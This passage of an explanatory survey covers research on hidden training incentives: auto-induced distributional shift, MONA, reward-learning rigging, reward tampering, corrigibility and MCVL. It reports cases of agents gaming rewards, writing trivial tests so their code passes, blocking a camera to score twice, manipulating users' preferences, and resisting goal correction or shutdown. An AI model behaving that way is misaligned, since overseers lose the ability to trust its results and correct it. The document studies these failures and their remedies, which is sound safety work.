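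## Can scoring the outcome of training reveal incentives that training itself hid?

Suppose a robot chef guesses each morning what its household will want for dinner. Training only corrects wrong guesses, so it never rewards the robot for how today's dinner affects tomorrow's appetite. But a robot that served pasta every night might end up with a household that expects pasta, so its guesses would nearly always be right. If the maker runs a thousand robots and regularly overwrites the worst guessers with copies of the best, the pasta-serving robots will spread, even though no single correction favoured them.

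Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built small tests for this effect. Auto-induced distributional shift is their name for a change that a learner's own behaviour causes in its data. Designers sometimes want such a shift. For example, a good collision alarm makes drivers brake, so the crashes it predicts don't happen. The shift that left the household eating only pasta was unwanted, because the maker was aiming for better guesses about the household's existing tastes.

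### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues separate three claims about an incentive:

- It is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's score.
- It is revealed if the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, given enough capacity and training.
- It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way.

An incentive is hidden when it exists but training does not reveal it. Ordinary machine learning routinely relies on incentives staying hidden. A model would score better if it memorised the test set, but researchers keep the test set out of training, so the model never learns to do this.

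A learner can also fail to pursue an incentive that has been revealed to it, perhaps because the behaviour is too hard to learn. Good behaviour in a complicated system is therefore weak evidence that an incentive is hidden. Krueger and colleagues made their tests extremely simple so that any learner would almost certainly pursue the incentive if it were revealed.

Hiding a learner's incentive to change people's tastes is different from rewarding it for keeping those tastes fixed. A news recommender rewarded for keeping tastes fixed might try to stop readers from being persuaded by a good argument.

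An earlier workshop paper, Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues' *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, described meta-learning as creating the incentive. The 2020 version more carefully states that the incentive was already there and that meta-learning can reveal it without any change to the loss or the rewards.

### Copying the best learners

The outer loop in most of these experiments is population-based training, or PBT, which trains many learners in parallel. Every T training steps, PBT ranks the learners and overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It then randomly adjusts every learner's hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate).

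In the two small tests, PBT ranked learners by their performance on the last step of the interval, so it scored them after they had adapted through T steps of training.

PBT has more control over the result than most outer loops. A method that only tunes the learning rate can affect a learner's behavior only through the training that follows. PBT copies the parameters themselves, so if one learner happens to develop a high-scoring behavior, its copies have that behavior too. PBT repeats this copying many times in a single training run, which gives it repeated chances to undo the effects of the inner loop's training.

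### A wrong prediction that makes the next one easier

In the supervised test, the learner has no inputs and predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, at every step. Both average zero, so the best prediction for the current step is always (0, 0). However, if the learner predicts a y₂ above 0.5, the next y₁ is exactly 0 instead of random.

Suppose y₁ normally has a variance of 1, the same as y₂. A learner that always predicts 0 for both then has an average squared error of 1 on each, or 2 in total. One that always predicts 0 for y₁ and just above 0.5 for y₂ has an average squared error of about 1.25 on y₂ and none on y₁. Predicting y₂ less accurately therefore lowers the total long-run error by more than a third.

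The inner loop is ordinary gradient descent. On average, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the second prediction ŷ₂ is 2ŷ₂, which pulls the prediction back towards zero. The gradient omits the prediction's effect on the next y₁ because the calculation treats the data as fixed. This omission hides an incentive that the designers don't want the learner to pursue. The original MAML programs left out a similar term, which stopped learners from exploring.

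Krueger and colleagues found that learners without an outer loop passed the test. With population-based training (PBT) and a large population, the learners' predictions for y₂ often rose. Random targets make each learner's predictions fluctuate, so some will exceed 0.5 by chance. On the next step, those learners have a y₁ that is easier to predict, so PBT is more likely to copy them, along with their wrong predictions for y₂.

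### A game against one's past self

The reinforcement learning test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here the agent plays against its own previous action, which it can't observe. The table shows the agent's reward.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
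| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

In each row, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating. But cooperating now adds 1 to the next reward, so an agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step and one that always defects earns −1/2. The designers want a myopic learner, which should defect, so an agent passes if it defects and fails if it mostly cooperates.

Cooperation counts as failure in this test because it means giving up reward now for an easier situation later. A learner trained only on immediate reward has no incentive to change its future data, so designers might rely on its myopia to prevent manipulation. If the learner cooperates anyway, that protection has failed.

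The conflict is easy to see in algebra. If the agent cooperates with probability p at every step, its average reward is

p − p/2 − 1/2

The first p is the reward from having cooperated last time, and p/2 is the reward lost by cooperating now. Raising p slightly therefore raises the long-run reward by half as much. A myopic learner's training holds the last action fixed, so the first p drops out and the slope is −1/2 instead of +1/2.

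The inner loop was REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that follows them. Krueger and colleagues set its discount factor to zero, so each action got credit only for its immediate reward. The agents learned to defect, as intended, when there was no outer loop, but they often learned to cooperate when PBT was added as the outer loop.

In both tests, shorter intervals and larger populations led to more failures. Shorter intervals gave PBT more opportunities to copy learners before the inner loop pulled them back. Larger populations were more likely to contain a few unusually far-sighted learners for PBT to copy. The game experiments used populations of 10, 100 and 1,000.

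### A longer horizon, or a correlation

The obvious explanation is that the outer loop scores a longer stretch of behaviour than the inner loop does. To test this separately, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training (PBT) with a second copy of REINFORCE, which adjusted the learners to raise their total reward over the last T steps.

A simplified calculation shows what to expect. Suppose the outer loop chooses p at the start of an interval and the agent keeps it for all T steps. The choice comes too late to affect the action before the interval, so p earns the cooperation bonus on only T − 1 steps but incurs the cost on all T. The slope of the total reward is

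(T − 1) − T/2 = T/2 − 1

This is −1/2 for T = 1, zero for T = 2 and +4 for T = 10. The experiment was more complicated because the inner loop kept changing p, but the result was consistent with these values. Agents cooperated only when T was greater than 1.

PBT produced cooperation even with T = 1, so a longer horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that PBT also exploits a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated last time, so it tends to receive the better row of rewards.

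A learner that cooperates 90% of the time earns an average reward of −0.05 on any single step, which is higher than the −0.45 earned by a learner that cooperates 10% of the time. Yet either learner would earn 1/2 more on that step by defecting than by cooperating. REINFORCE favours defection because it compares actions within one learner, but PBT compares learners with each other, so it can favour cooperation without adding up rewards over time.

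In an example from Krueger and colleagues, five learners all cooperate until one switches to defecting. After each round, PBT replaces the worst learner with a copy of the best. The table extends their example by one round.

| Round | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 | What PBT does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies 1 over 2 |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies 2 over 1 |
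| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over 1 or 2 |

A defector is ahead for only one round, because in the next round it plays against its own defection. PBT replaces the other defector after round 5 under the same rule, and all five learners are cooperators again.

The example explains how cooperation survives but not how it starts. In a population of steady defectors, the first learner to cooperate would earn −1 and PBT would overwrite it at once. But in the experiments, each learner started with a random probability of defecting, centred on one half, so PBT had plenty of cooperative learners to copy from the first step.

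### Failure without any outer loop

If a correlation is enough, an outer loop may not be necessary. Krueger and colleagues tested this with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. Their agent chose at random 10% of the time and otherwise took the action with the higher estimate. They again set the discount factor to zero.

If past cooperation and past defection were equally common, the agent's estimates would be the averages of the two columns in the reward table, 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, so it would defect. But if the agent usually repeats its last action, most of its cooperation follows cooperation, which earns 0, and most of its defection follows defection, which earns −1/2, so cooperating looks better.

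The agent can then alternate between cooperating and defecting as the two estimates change. During a run of cooperation, an occasional random defection earns 1/2 and raises the estimate for defecting. Once that estimate is higher, the agent switches to defecting. Its first defection earns a high reward, but the next ones earn −1/2 each and lower the estimate until the agent goes back to cooperating. Each estimate reflects the rewards that accompanied its action, whether or not the action caused them.

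In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time, with both estimates near −0.07. In the other 20, it learned to defect. Cooperation also persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps instead of 3,000, although Krueger and colleagues had no proof that it would last forever.

The researchers induced the failures by giving each agent one artificial memory, of defecting after a defection and earning −1/2, and starting the game as if the agent had just cooperated. Without a start of this kind, every agent learned to defect. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how often Q-learning would fail in practice, but good evidence that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour and that removing the outer loop isn't always enough.

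### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user visits and a small neural network predicts which type of article the user will click on. It picks the top article according to its predictions. Showing the article has two effects, which the researchers built into the simulation:

- The user's type becomes more or less likely to visit again, depending on how much it likes the article.
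- Users of that type become more interested in similar articles.

The network can therefore become more accurate by predicting better, by driving away users who are hard to predict, or by narrowing the remaining users' interests. The researchers trained 20 networks at a time, each with its own simulated audience, and ran 20 trials with PBT and 20 without. Every ten steps, PBT selected for accuracy by copying networks, without changing the hyperparameters.

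With PBT, accuracy rose faster. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Audiences typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

More accurate networks might cause more shift whatever the training method, so Krueger and colleagues also compared networks at equal accuracy. Networks trained with PBT caused less shift than the others below about 60% accuracy and more shift above it. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive that PBT reveals. If they are right, a trial with a weak recommender could look reassuring but be little evidence of how a better one would behave.

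This comparison can't fully separate skill from manipulation. An audience of one type is easier to predict, so accuracy partly reflects the change in audience. A sealed audit based on the original users would not reward the learner for driving users away, but it would go out of date as people's interests changed for other reasons.

The simulation is crude and provides no evidence of how much real news sites change their readers. The results held across a range of settings, but only if the user types were about equally common at the start and the mix of users changed faster than their interests did.

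### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. They run several copies of the environment and move every learner to a different copy at each step. If there are more copies than steps in the interval, the outer loop scores each learner before that learner returns to any copy.

When learners are swapped between environments in the prisoner's dilemma test, a learner that cooperates still gives up 1/2, but the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. Population-based training (PBT) ranks learners against each other, so cooperating helps a rival. Swapping also weakens the correlation, because a learner's own behavior no longer determines which row of the table it faces.

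Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, and none of the Q-learning agents learned to cooperate regularly. The main exception was PBT with ten learners and an interval of one step, where the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With so few learners and so much copying, the previous learner in an environment may often have been a near-copy of the current one, which would restore some of the correlation.

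In the news simulation, context swapping had no noticeable effect on the speed or extent of the shift under PBT, and without PBT it mainly made learning worse. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this setting, because the audiences diverge and the best prediction for one may be wrong for another. The method also assumes that the copies don't influence each other, which would be a problem on a real news site, where readers talk to one another.

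### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A myopic learner may also be less useful. A robot chef trained only on tonight's dinner would never learn to soak beans for tomorrow. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep training myopic without losing all such planning. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer judges how useful each action looks for the future, and the agent receives that judgement as an immediate reward:

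reward for an action = its immediate reward + the overseer's approval

Training then maximises this sum one step at a time. The robot learns to soak beans because someone who knows how to cook approves when it does, not because training traced a good meal back to the soaking. If the robot found an obscure way to raise tomorrow's score, it would gain nothing unless the overseer thought the action looked useful.

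Farquhar and colleagues analyse this with a causal influence diagram. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect its reward through that thing. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent an incentive to control every later state and reward, while MONA limits this to the current state, reward and approval. They also prove that if approval equals the future reward an expert would earn, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert.

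One of their experiments resembles the supervised test, because an early action makes it easier to score well later. The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash first writes test cases for a programming problem and then writes a program. The first reward depends on whether the tests are valid and correct, but not on whether they cover the whole problem. The second depends on how many of those tests the program passes.

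With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. It got a high measured reward but did badly on the researchers' own held-out tests. MONA used the same rewards but kept the reward for writing the program from reinforcing the earlier choice of tests. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. The model tried the trick during training under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

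In another experiment, an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole while a camera watches. The episode ends when the camera records a box going in, so the agent can score with both boxes if it first blocks the camera with one of them. Agents trained fully myopically with accurate approval did not do this. As Farquhar and colleagues lengthened the horizon, the agent became more likely to block the camera. When they made the approval noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without cheating.

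*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for a neural network agent from the original researchers' released data. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases, and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it blocked the camera and scored twice in 0.0% of cases, and did the task as intended in 99.9%.

Those results used approval computed from a known good policy, which real designers wouldn't have. Heath replaced this approval with simple classifiers that learned to predict intended and cheating behaviour from examples. The best run showed no cheating, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly one run per setting. An agent that can hardly push a box into a hole has little chance to cheat, so the lack of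 cheating may only mean that the agent learned very little.

### Where short-sighted training can still fail

MONA depends on the overseer not using the actual results of an action when judging it. If the overseer bases approval on how the rest of the task plays out, those results flow back into training. In an experiment on loan decisions, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model complete the task and used the outcome as approval, and the model they were training learned to exploit the frozen one. An overseer who uses the final reward as approval has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

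Selecting among trained models can reintroduce the same information. Suppose a developer trains twenty models with MONA and keeps the one with the highest total reward. In the programming experiment, total reward was highest for models that wrote trivial tests, so this choice would favour any model that had drifted towards writing them. MONA's incentive analysis covers how each action is trained, not a later choice among finished models. Choosing once among twenty models is a far weaker form of selection than PBT's constant copying, and Krueger and colleagues' results suggest that both the number of learners and the frequency of copying matter. SCoRe's designers also chose among versions of their model by training reward.

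Myopic training can also keep a system from finding good strategies that people don't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues expect that MONA would rarely, if ever, discover something like the Go program AlphaGo's move 37, which experts first took for a blunder, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. They advise against using MONA on current systems, where they think developers can still detect and correct most cheating. They intend it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

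MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step either. In the programming experiment, a model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The agent also keeps an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, for example by making a useless action look promising to the person rating it.

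## What if the learner can steer what it is learning to pursue?

In the cases so far, the learner's goal was fixed. Some systems also have to learn their goal. For example, a robot chef might have to ask whether a household wants quick meals or elaborate ones. If it is scored on whichever goal it ends up with, it has a reason to ask the person who will choose the meals that are easier to make. Unlike the pasta-serving robots, which changed the household they were trying to predict, this robot changes what counts as success.

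*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses an agent that learns its reward function while pursuing it. Such an agent can benefit from influencing the feedback it learns from.

In their main example, a child chooses a career by asking one parent. The parent says "banker" or "doctor", and the child treats the answer as final. Banking brings rewards more easily, so a child who ends up with the banker's reward function scores 10, and one who ends up with the doctor's scores 1. The value of a policy π is

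V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R(h)

Here h is a complete history of actions and answers, and R is a reward function. The learning process ρ gives the probability that the learner ends up with R after h. A policy can raise V by getting more reward under a given reward function, or by making a reward function that gives higher rewards more likely.

### When is asking a way of learning?

That depends on what the child believes the parents will say. Armstrong and colleagues compare three sets of beliefs.

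| What the child believes | If it asks the mother | If it asks the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Even chance of each career | Even chance of each career | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Even chance of each career | Even chance of each career | Unriggable but influenceable |
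| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

A process is uninfluenceable if there is a rule η that assigns reward functions to possible worlds μ, such that for every R and h

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h)

The world determines which reward function is right, and the learner's experience only helps it work out which world it is in. If the parents agree, their shared opinion is a fact about the world, and the learner can discover it by asking either of them.

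No such rule exists if the parents answer independently. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes a banker and a child who asks the father becomes a doctor, so the rule would have to make both careers certain in the same world, which is impossible.

The definition of unriggable is weaker. Let e_ρ(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R, the average of the reward functions the learner might have after history h. The process is unriggable if, from any partial history h_m, the sum

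Σ_h P(h | h_m, π) e_ρ(h)

is the same for every policy π. In words, nothing the learner does can shift the average reward function it expects to end up with. With independent parents, this average is half banker and half doctor whichever parent the child asks. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1. Choosing a parent then amounts to choosing a career, and the child learns nothing by asking.

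Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that if the set of possible worlds is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function and the same best behaviour. The counterpart can use strange reward functions, though. In the example of the independent parents, if both parents would say "banker", the child's reward is 1.5 times the banker's function minus half the doctor's.

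### Reversing the goal without changing the odds

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides, so that if it then plays white, it is rewarded if black wins.

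Either way, the agent has an even chance of each reward function, so the process is unriggable. But losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one. The agent therefore does best by swapping the rewards and then losing, the opposite of what the designers wanted. The definition allows this because it averages over the coin flip and doesn't depend on which reward function goes with which side.

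### Accepting a certain loss

If the process is riggable, the agent may even choose an action that is worse under every reward function it could end up with. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 point whichever career the child ends up with.

| Action | Banker's reward function | Doctor's reward function | Function the child ends up with | Score |
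|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker's | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor's | 1 |

Asking the father scores 1 point higher than asking the mother under both reward functions. The child still asks the mother, because asking her scores 9 under one function and asking the father scores 1 under the other. The child changes which reward function is used to score it, whereas a model that spoils its first answer changes the baseline from which its improvement is measured.

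Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent whose learning process is unriggable never accepts a guaranteed loss of this kind. Some riggable processes don't lead to such a loss either. But in any riggable process, the reward functions can be replaced with others that make the best policy accept a guaranteed loss, even though the structure of the learning process stays the same.

### Asking what would have happened

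Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the goal on what the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy. In their example, an agent told to maximise the reward function that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write that function itself. If the instruction instead refers to what someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing in the envelope.

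For a default policy π₀, the new rule is

P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h, ρ)

For each possible world, the original learning process turns the histories that the default policy would have produced into reward functions. The agent's actual policy doesn't appear in the formula, so this method makes any learning process uninfluenceable.

The researchers tested the remedy in a grid of 12 squares. The father is one square west of the agent and the mother is two squares east. Money lies directly north and a stethoscope lies south. Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 under the banker's reward function, reaching the stethoscope gives 1 under the doctor's, and each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward. An agent that asks nobody gets the average of the two functions. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so the correct goal is whatever she would say. The researchers trained each agent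 1,000 times with Q-learning. The table shows the values of the policies each agent learned.

| Parents' answers | Standard agent, by its own score | Standard agent, by the correct goal | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, even chances | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always agree, even chances | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

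When the mother would say "banker", the standard agent lost 0.4 points by walking over to hear an answer it could already predict. When both parents would say "doctor", it did not ask. Without an answer, it could go to the money and count half of the 10 points, even though the money was worth nothing under the goal either parent would have given the agent.

With independent parents, the standard agent asked the father because he was closer. Its low score depends on the researchers' decision to treat the mother's answer as the correct goal. The case where both parents say "doctor" is stronger evidence, because the agent would be wrong whichever parent had authority.

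### What the designer has to settle first

The choice of default policy can decide the goal. If the parents disagree, a default of walking to the father would make "doctor" the correct answer. The designer also has to define "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine, which Armstrong and colleagues leave as an open problem. They add that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers therefore have to get a lot right in advance, even though reward learning is attractive partly because it lets them correct mistakes later.

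*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), adds that the agent must be able to learn how its reward function would have developed under the default policy. This is feasible only if the reward function develops by the same process in the real and imagined cases. An uninfluenceable agent can also have a strong incentive to learn what the reward function would have been, and might forcefully interrogate the user to find out.

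### Judging changes by present goals

Another proposal is for the agent to judge any change to its goals by the goals it has now. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) study this in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They imagine a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it type a command that replaces its goal of winning with one that gives the maximum score whatever happens.

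An agent will enter the command if it judges the future by the goal it will have at that time. The child in Armstrong and colleagues' example makes the same kind of choice, because its score comes from the goal it ends up with. An agent that judges the future by its present goal, and understands that the command would change how it plays later, won't enter it, because its future self would stop trying to win. If the agent doesn't foresee this change, it is indifferent to the command and might enter it by accident.

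However, an agent that protects its present goal will also protect a mistaken one. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues show this with a grid of rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function wrongly favours rocks. The agent gets the right function if it walks past the user, and it can also change the function by stepping on certain squares.

- An ordinary reward-maximising agent sets the function to reward both objects, and collects both.
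- An agent that judges by its present function and foresees the effects of changing it avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that judges by its present function, and plans as if that function will never change, has no reason to avoid the user or to alter the function. It gets the correction on its way and collects diamonds.

Ignoring future changes to the reward function is useful here, although it exposed the chess player to accidents. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues say the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

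Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tries to keep careful planning while making the agent accept corrections. The agent gets a free way to refuse any update, and its reward for an action is

value of the action under its present goal if it refuses updates + a small bonus if it accepts them

Because the agent isn't penalized for refusing, it has no reason to block updates in other ways. The value term is the same whether or not the agent accepts, so the bonus gives it a reason to accept. Training has to be myopic, or the agent would again have a reason to protect its goal to get later rewards. In one gridworld, the intended behaviour is to walk straight to a target and accept any request to shut down on the way. A fixed penalty for refusing would make it worthwhile to take a detour and disable the requests first, whereas under Hudson's reward the detour only wastes time.

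This leaves open which of a person's goals should count when those goals change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a recommender that can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first conspiracy video at −100, but after it has changed him he rates each further one at 100. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings as they arrive will convert him if the interaction lasts more than two steps. Using only his initial preferences prevents this, but if Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system starts, the system will keep him that way. The paper compares eight possible objectives, and each one either encourages some undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many settings the best action is to do nothing.

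### Forecasting an update before accepting it

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) turned the idea of judging changes by present values into a working training method, *Modification-Considering Value Learning* (MCVL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, new experience can change what the learner values. MCVL therefore treats each transition (a state, an action, the reward and the next state) as a proposed change to the learner.

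If the reward is close to what the learner's own reward model predicted, MCVL accepts the transition without a check. Otherwise it makes two copies of the learner and trains them for the same number of steps, 5,000 in the gridworlds. One copy trains with the new transition and the other without it. MCVL then runs both resulting policies and scores them with the original learner's current estimates, which it holds fixed:

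score = Σ_{t<n} γ^t R̂(s_t, a_t) + γ^n Q̂(s_n, a_n)

R̂ is the reward model's prediction for each of the first n steps, and Q̂ is the learner's estimate of all the reward after that. The learner keeps the transition if the copy trained with it scores at least as well. Otherwise, MCVL discards the transition and restarts the episode.

This is a post-adaptation score, but MCVL uses it to prevent gaming. Training doesn't push the learner to raise the score, because MCVL uses it only to filter data. Both copies also start from the same parameters, so a poor start gives neither copy an advantage.

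Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four gridworlds and on three simulated robots, each with a built-in exploit.

| Environment | Intended task | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upwards | Repeatedly press a 5-point button while moving the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a forbidden square | Cross it when no supervisor is present |
| Tomato Watering | Water dry tomatoes | Use a bucket that makes every square look like a watered tomato |
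| Rocks and Diamonds | Deliver diamonds and no rocks | Flip a switch that makes rocks worth 10 points |
| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | Hold the arm over a hidden spot for 50 points |
| Ant | Run forwards | Hit the ground hard enough to trigger a faulty sensor |
| HalfCheetah | Run forwards | Run with the front of the body low enough to trigger a faulty sensor |

The ordinary learners picked up the exploits. In all seven environments, MCVL performed about as well as an "oracle" trained on the true reward. MCVL also accepted harmless bonuses. In a version of Box Moving where the 5-point bonus didn't interfere with the task, it rejected nothing and learned the best policy.

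The learner first needs some experience without exploits, or it cannot distinguish progress from cheating. For the gridworlds, the researchers removed the exploit during this early training. For the robots, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the exploit. In Box Moving, 300 steps of early training kept the learner from cheating in every run, but without early training it cheated like an ordinary learner.

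Opryshko and colleagues also prove a guarantee. If each copy's score is within ε of its true performance, the difference between the two scores is off by at most 2ε. MCVL then rejects any transition that would lower true performance by more than 2ε, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. The worst case can be loose. With the gridworld settings (n = 30 and γ = 0.95), their formula gives

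ε ≈ 15.7 × (largest error in R̂) + 0.21 × (largest error in Q̂)

An error of 0.1 in the reward model could therefore contribute about 1.6 to ε. The researchers expect the real gap to be smaller, because the same errors affect both scores and largely cancel.

### How much does the forecast add?

Opryshko and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which did nearly as well. They froze the reward model after the early training and let the learner train on the model's predictions, with no forecasts and no rejections. This matched the oracle in five of the seven environments. It failed badly in Absent Supervisor, where nine of ten runs were below the oracle's worst run. It also failed in Tomato Watering, but there MCVL's check used a model of the true state of the tomatoes, which the simpler method didn't have. The clearest evidence that the check itself helps therefore comes from one environment,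 Absent Supervisor. On the robots, MCVL took between 1.8 and 4.2 times as long to train as the ordinary learner.

The long forecast does matter in MCVL. When the researchers instead compared the policy before and after a single training step, the check didn't reliably prevent cheating. A single step rarely changes the policy, and by the time one does, the learner's own estimates already favour the exploit.

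MCVL can't reject behaviour that the learner already values. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of the racing boat that circled to collect powerups. If its reward model had learned that powerups are valuable, MCVL would allow the circling. Unfamiliar surroundings also make MCVL less reliable. When the researchers raised the number of supervisors in Absent Supervisor from 1 to 10, which changed only how the grid looked, MCVL detected the exploit less consistently. Most of the tests also used the true simulator to make forecasts. The researchers tried a learned simulator only in Box Moving, where it worked.

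Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove a more general limit on automatic checks. If an update can be any program, no check that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and nothing else. An update could run the check on itself, then behave well if rejected and badly if accepted. A single transition in MCVL is not a program and can't do this, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly.

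Another of their results is closer to MCVL's situation. Time-limited checks can reliably find improvements in a limited score, but Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise that score but lower true performance. MCVL's guarantee likewise covers one transition at a time, and its reward model keeps learning from the transitions it accepts, so small mistakes could build up. Opryshko and colleagues expect, however, that successful filtering will help keep the model accurate.

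## What happens when language models are scored on the updates they choose?

MCVL filtered a learner's updates, but the data for those updates came from ordinary experience. A language model can write that data itself. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, a method that trains models to do this. The model writes a self-edit, which contains training data for its next update and sometimes settings such as the learning rate. Its reward depends on how well it performs after training on that data, so SEAL uses a post-adaptation score.

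### How SEAL works

One experiment tested whether a model could absorb the facts in a passage by training on its own notes. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, and the passages and questions came from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. A round of training had five steps:

1. The model reads a passage and lists its implications. It does this five times, which gives five self-edits.
2. For each self-edit, the program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the passage and the list.
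3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Another model, GPT-4.1, marks the answers against reference answers.
4. The program runs this test three times per self-edit and keeps the self-edit with the highest average accuracy.
5. After doing this for 50 passages, the program fine-tunes the original model on the 50 winners, so that it writes more self-edits like them.

Each round required 750 fine-tuning runs, which took about six hours on two high-end GPUs. After two rounds, Zweiger and colleagues tested the model on 200 new passages, fine-tuning it either on one passage at a time or on all 200 together.

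| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the untrained model's notes | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's notes | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped. SEAL's notes worked slightly better than those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

A self-edit that helps one version of the model may not help the next, so the researchers collected new self-edits and rewards in every round. When they computed the gradient, they treated the reward r as a fixed number, which gives

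average of r × ∇log p_θ(SE | C)

Here C is the passage, SE is the self-edit, and p_θ is the probability that the model writes the self-edit. The gradient has the same form as E-MAML's term for crediting early data, but lacks MAML's usual term for improving the starting point. A model that knew less at the start could improve more, but this gradient doesn't reinforce knowing less.

The other experiment used ARC puzzles, in which the model has to infer a rule from a few example grids. In each self-edit, the model, Llama-3.2-1B, chose the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, which parts of the text to train on, and how to create extra examples by rotating or resizing the grids. The program reinforced these choices if the copy fine-tuned with them solved the puzzle's test grid.

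Zweiger and colleagues trained a model on 11 puzzles and tested it on 8 others, with five self-edits for each test puzzle. After SEAL training, 72.5% of the self-edits (29 of 40) led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. Without any fine-tuning, the model solved none of the puzzles.

The researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with good settings, and one fixed, human-chosen configuration solved all eight. The model could therefore have scored 100% by writing the same settings every time, without looking at the examples. Yin and colleagues found memorization in this situation. The result is good evidence that the model learned to write better settings, but not that it learned to adapt them to each puzzle.

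### What SEAL's reward leaves out

Each reward comes from testing one self-edit on one passage or puzzle, so the reward doesn't fall if the self-edit makes the model forget something else. Zweiger and colleagues measured some of this forgetting. They fine-tuned a model on eight passages in turn and, after each update, retested it on the earlier passages but not on its other abilities. Accuracy on those passages gradually fell but didn't collapse. They suggest adding a penalty for such losses to the reward.

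A self-edit might also fit the test questions without teaching the rest of the passage. The model can't copy the questions, because it sees only the passage when it writes its notes, but over many rounds it could learn what SQuAD questions usually cover and leave out everything else. Testing on new passages doesn't rule this out, because their questions are of the same kind. The researchers didn't test the model on other kinds of question.

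They did compare several formats for the notes, which gives some indirect evidence:

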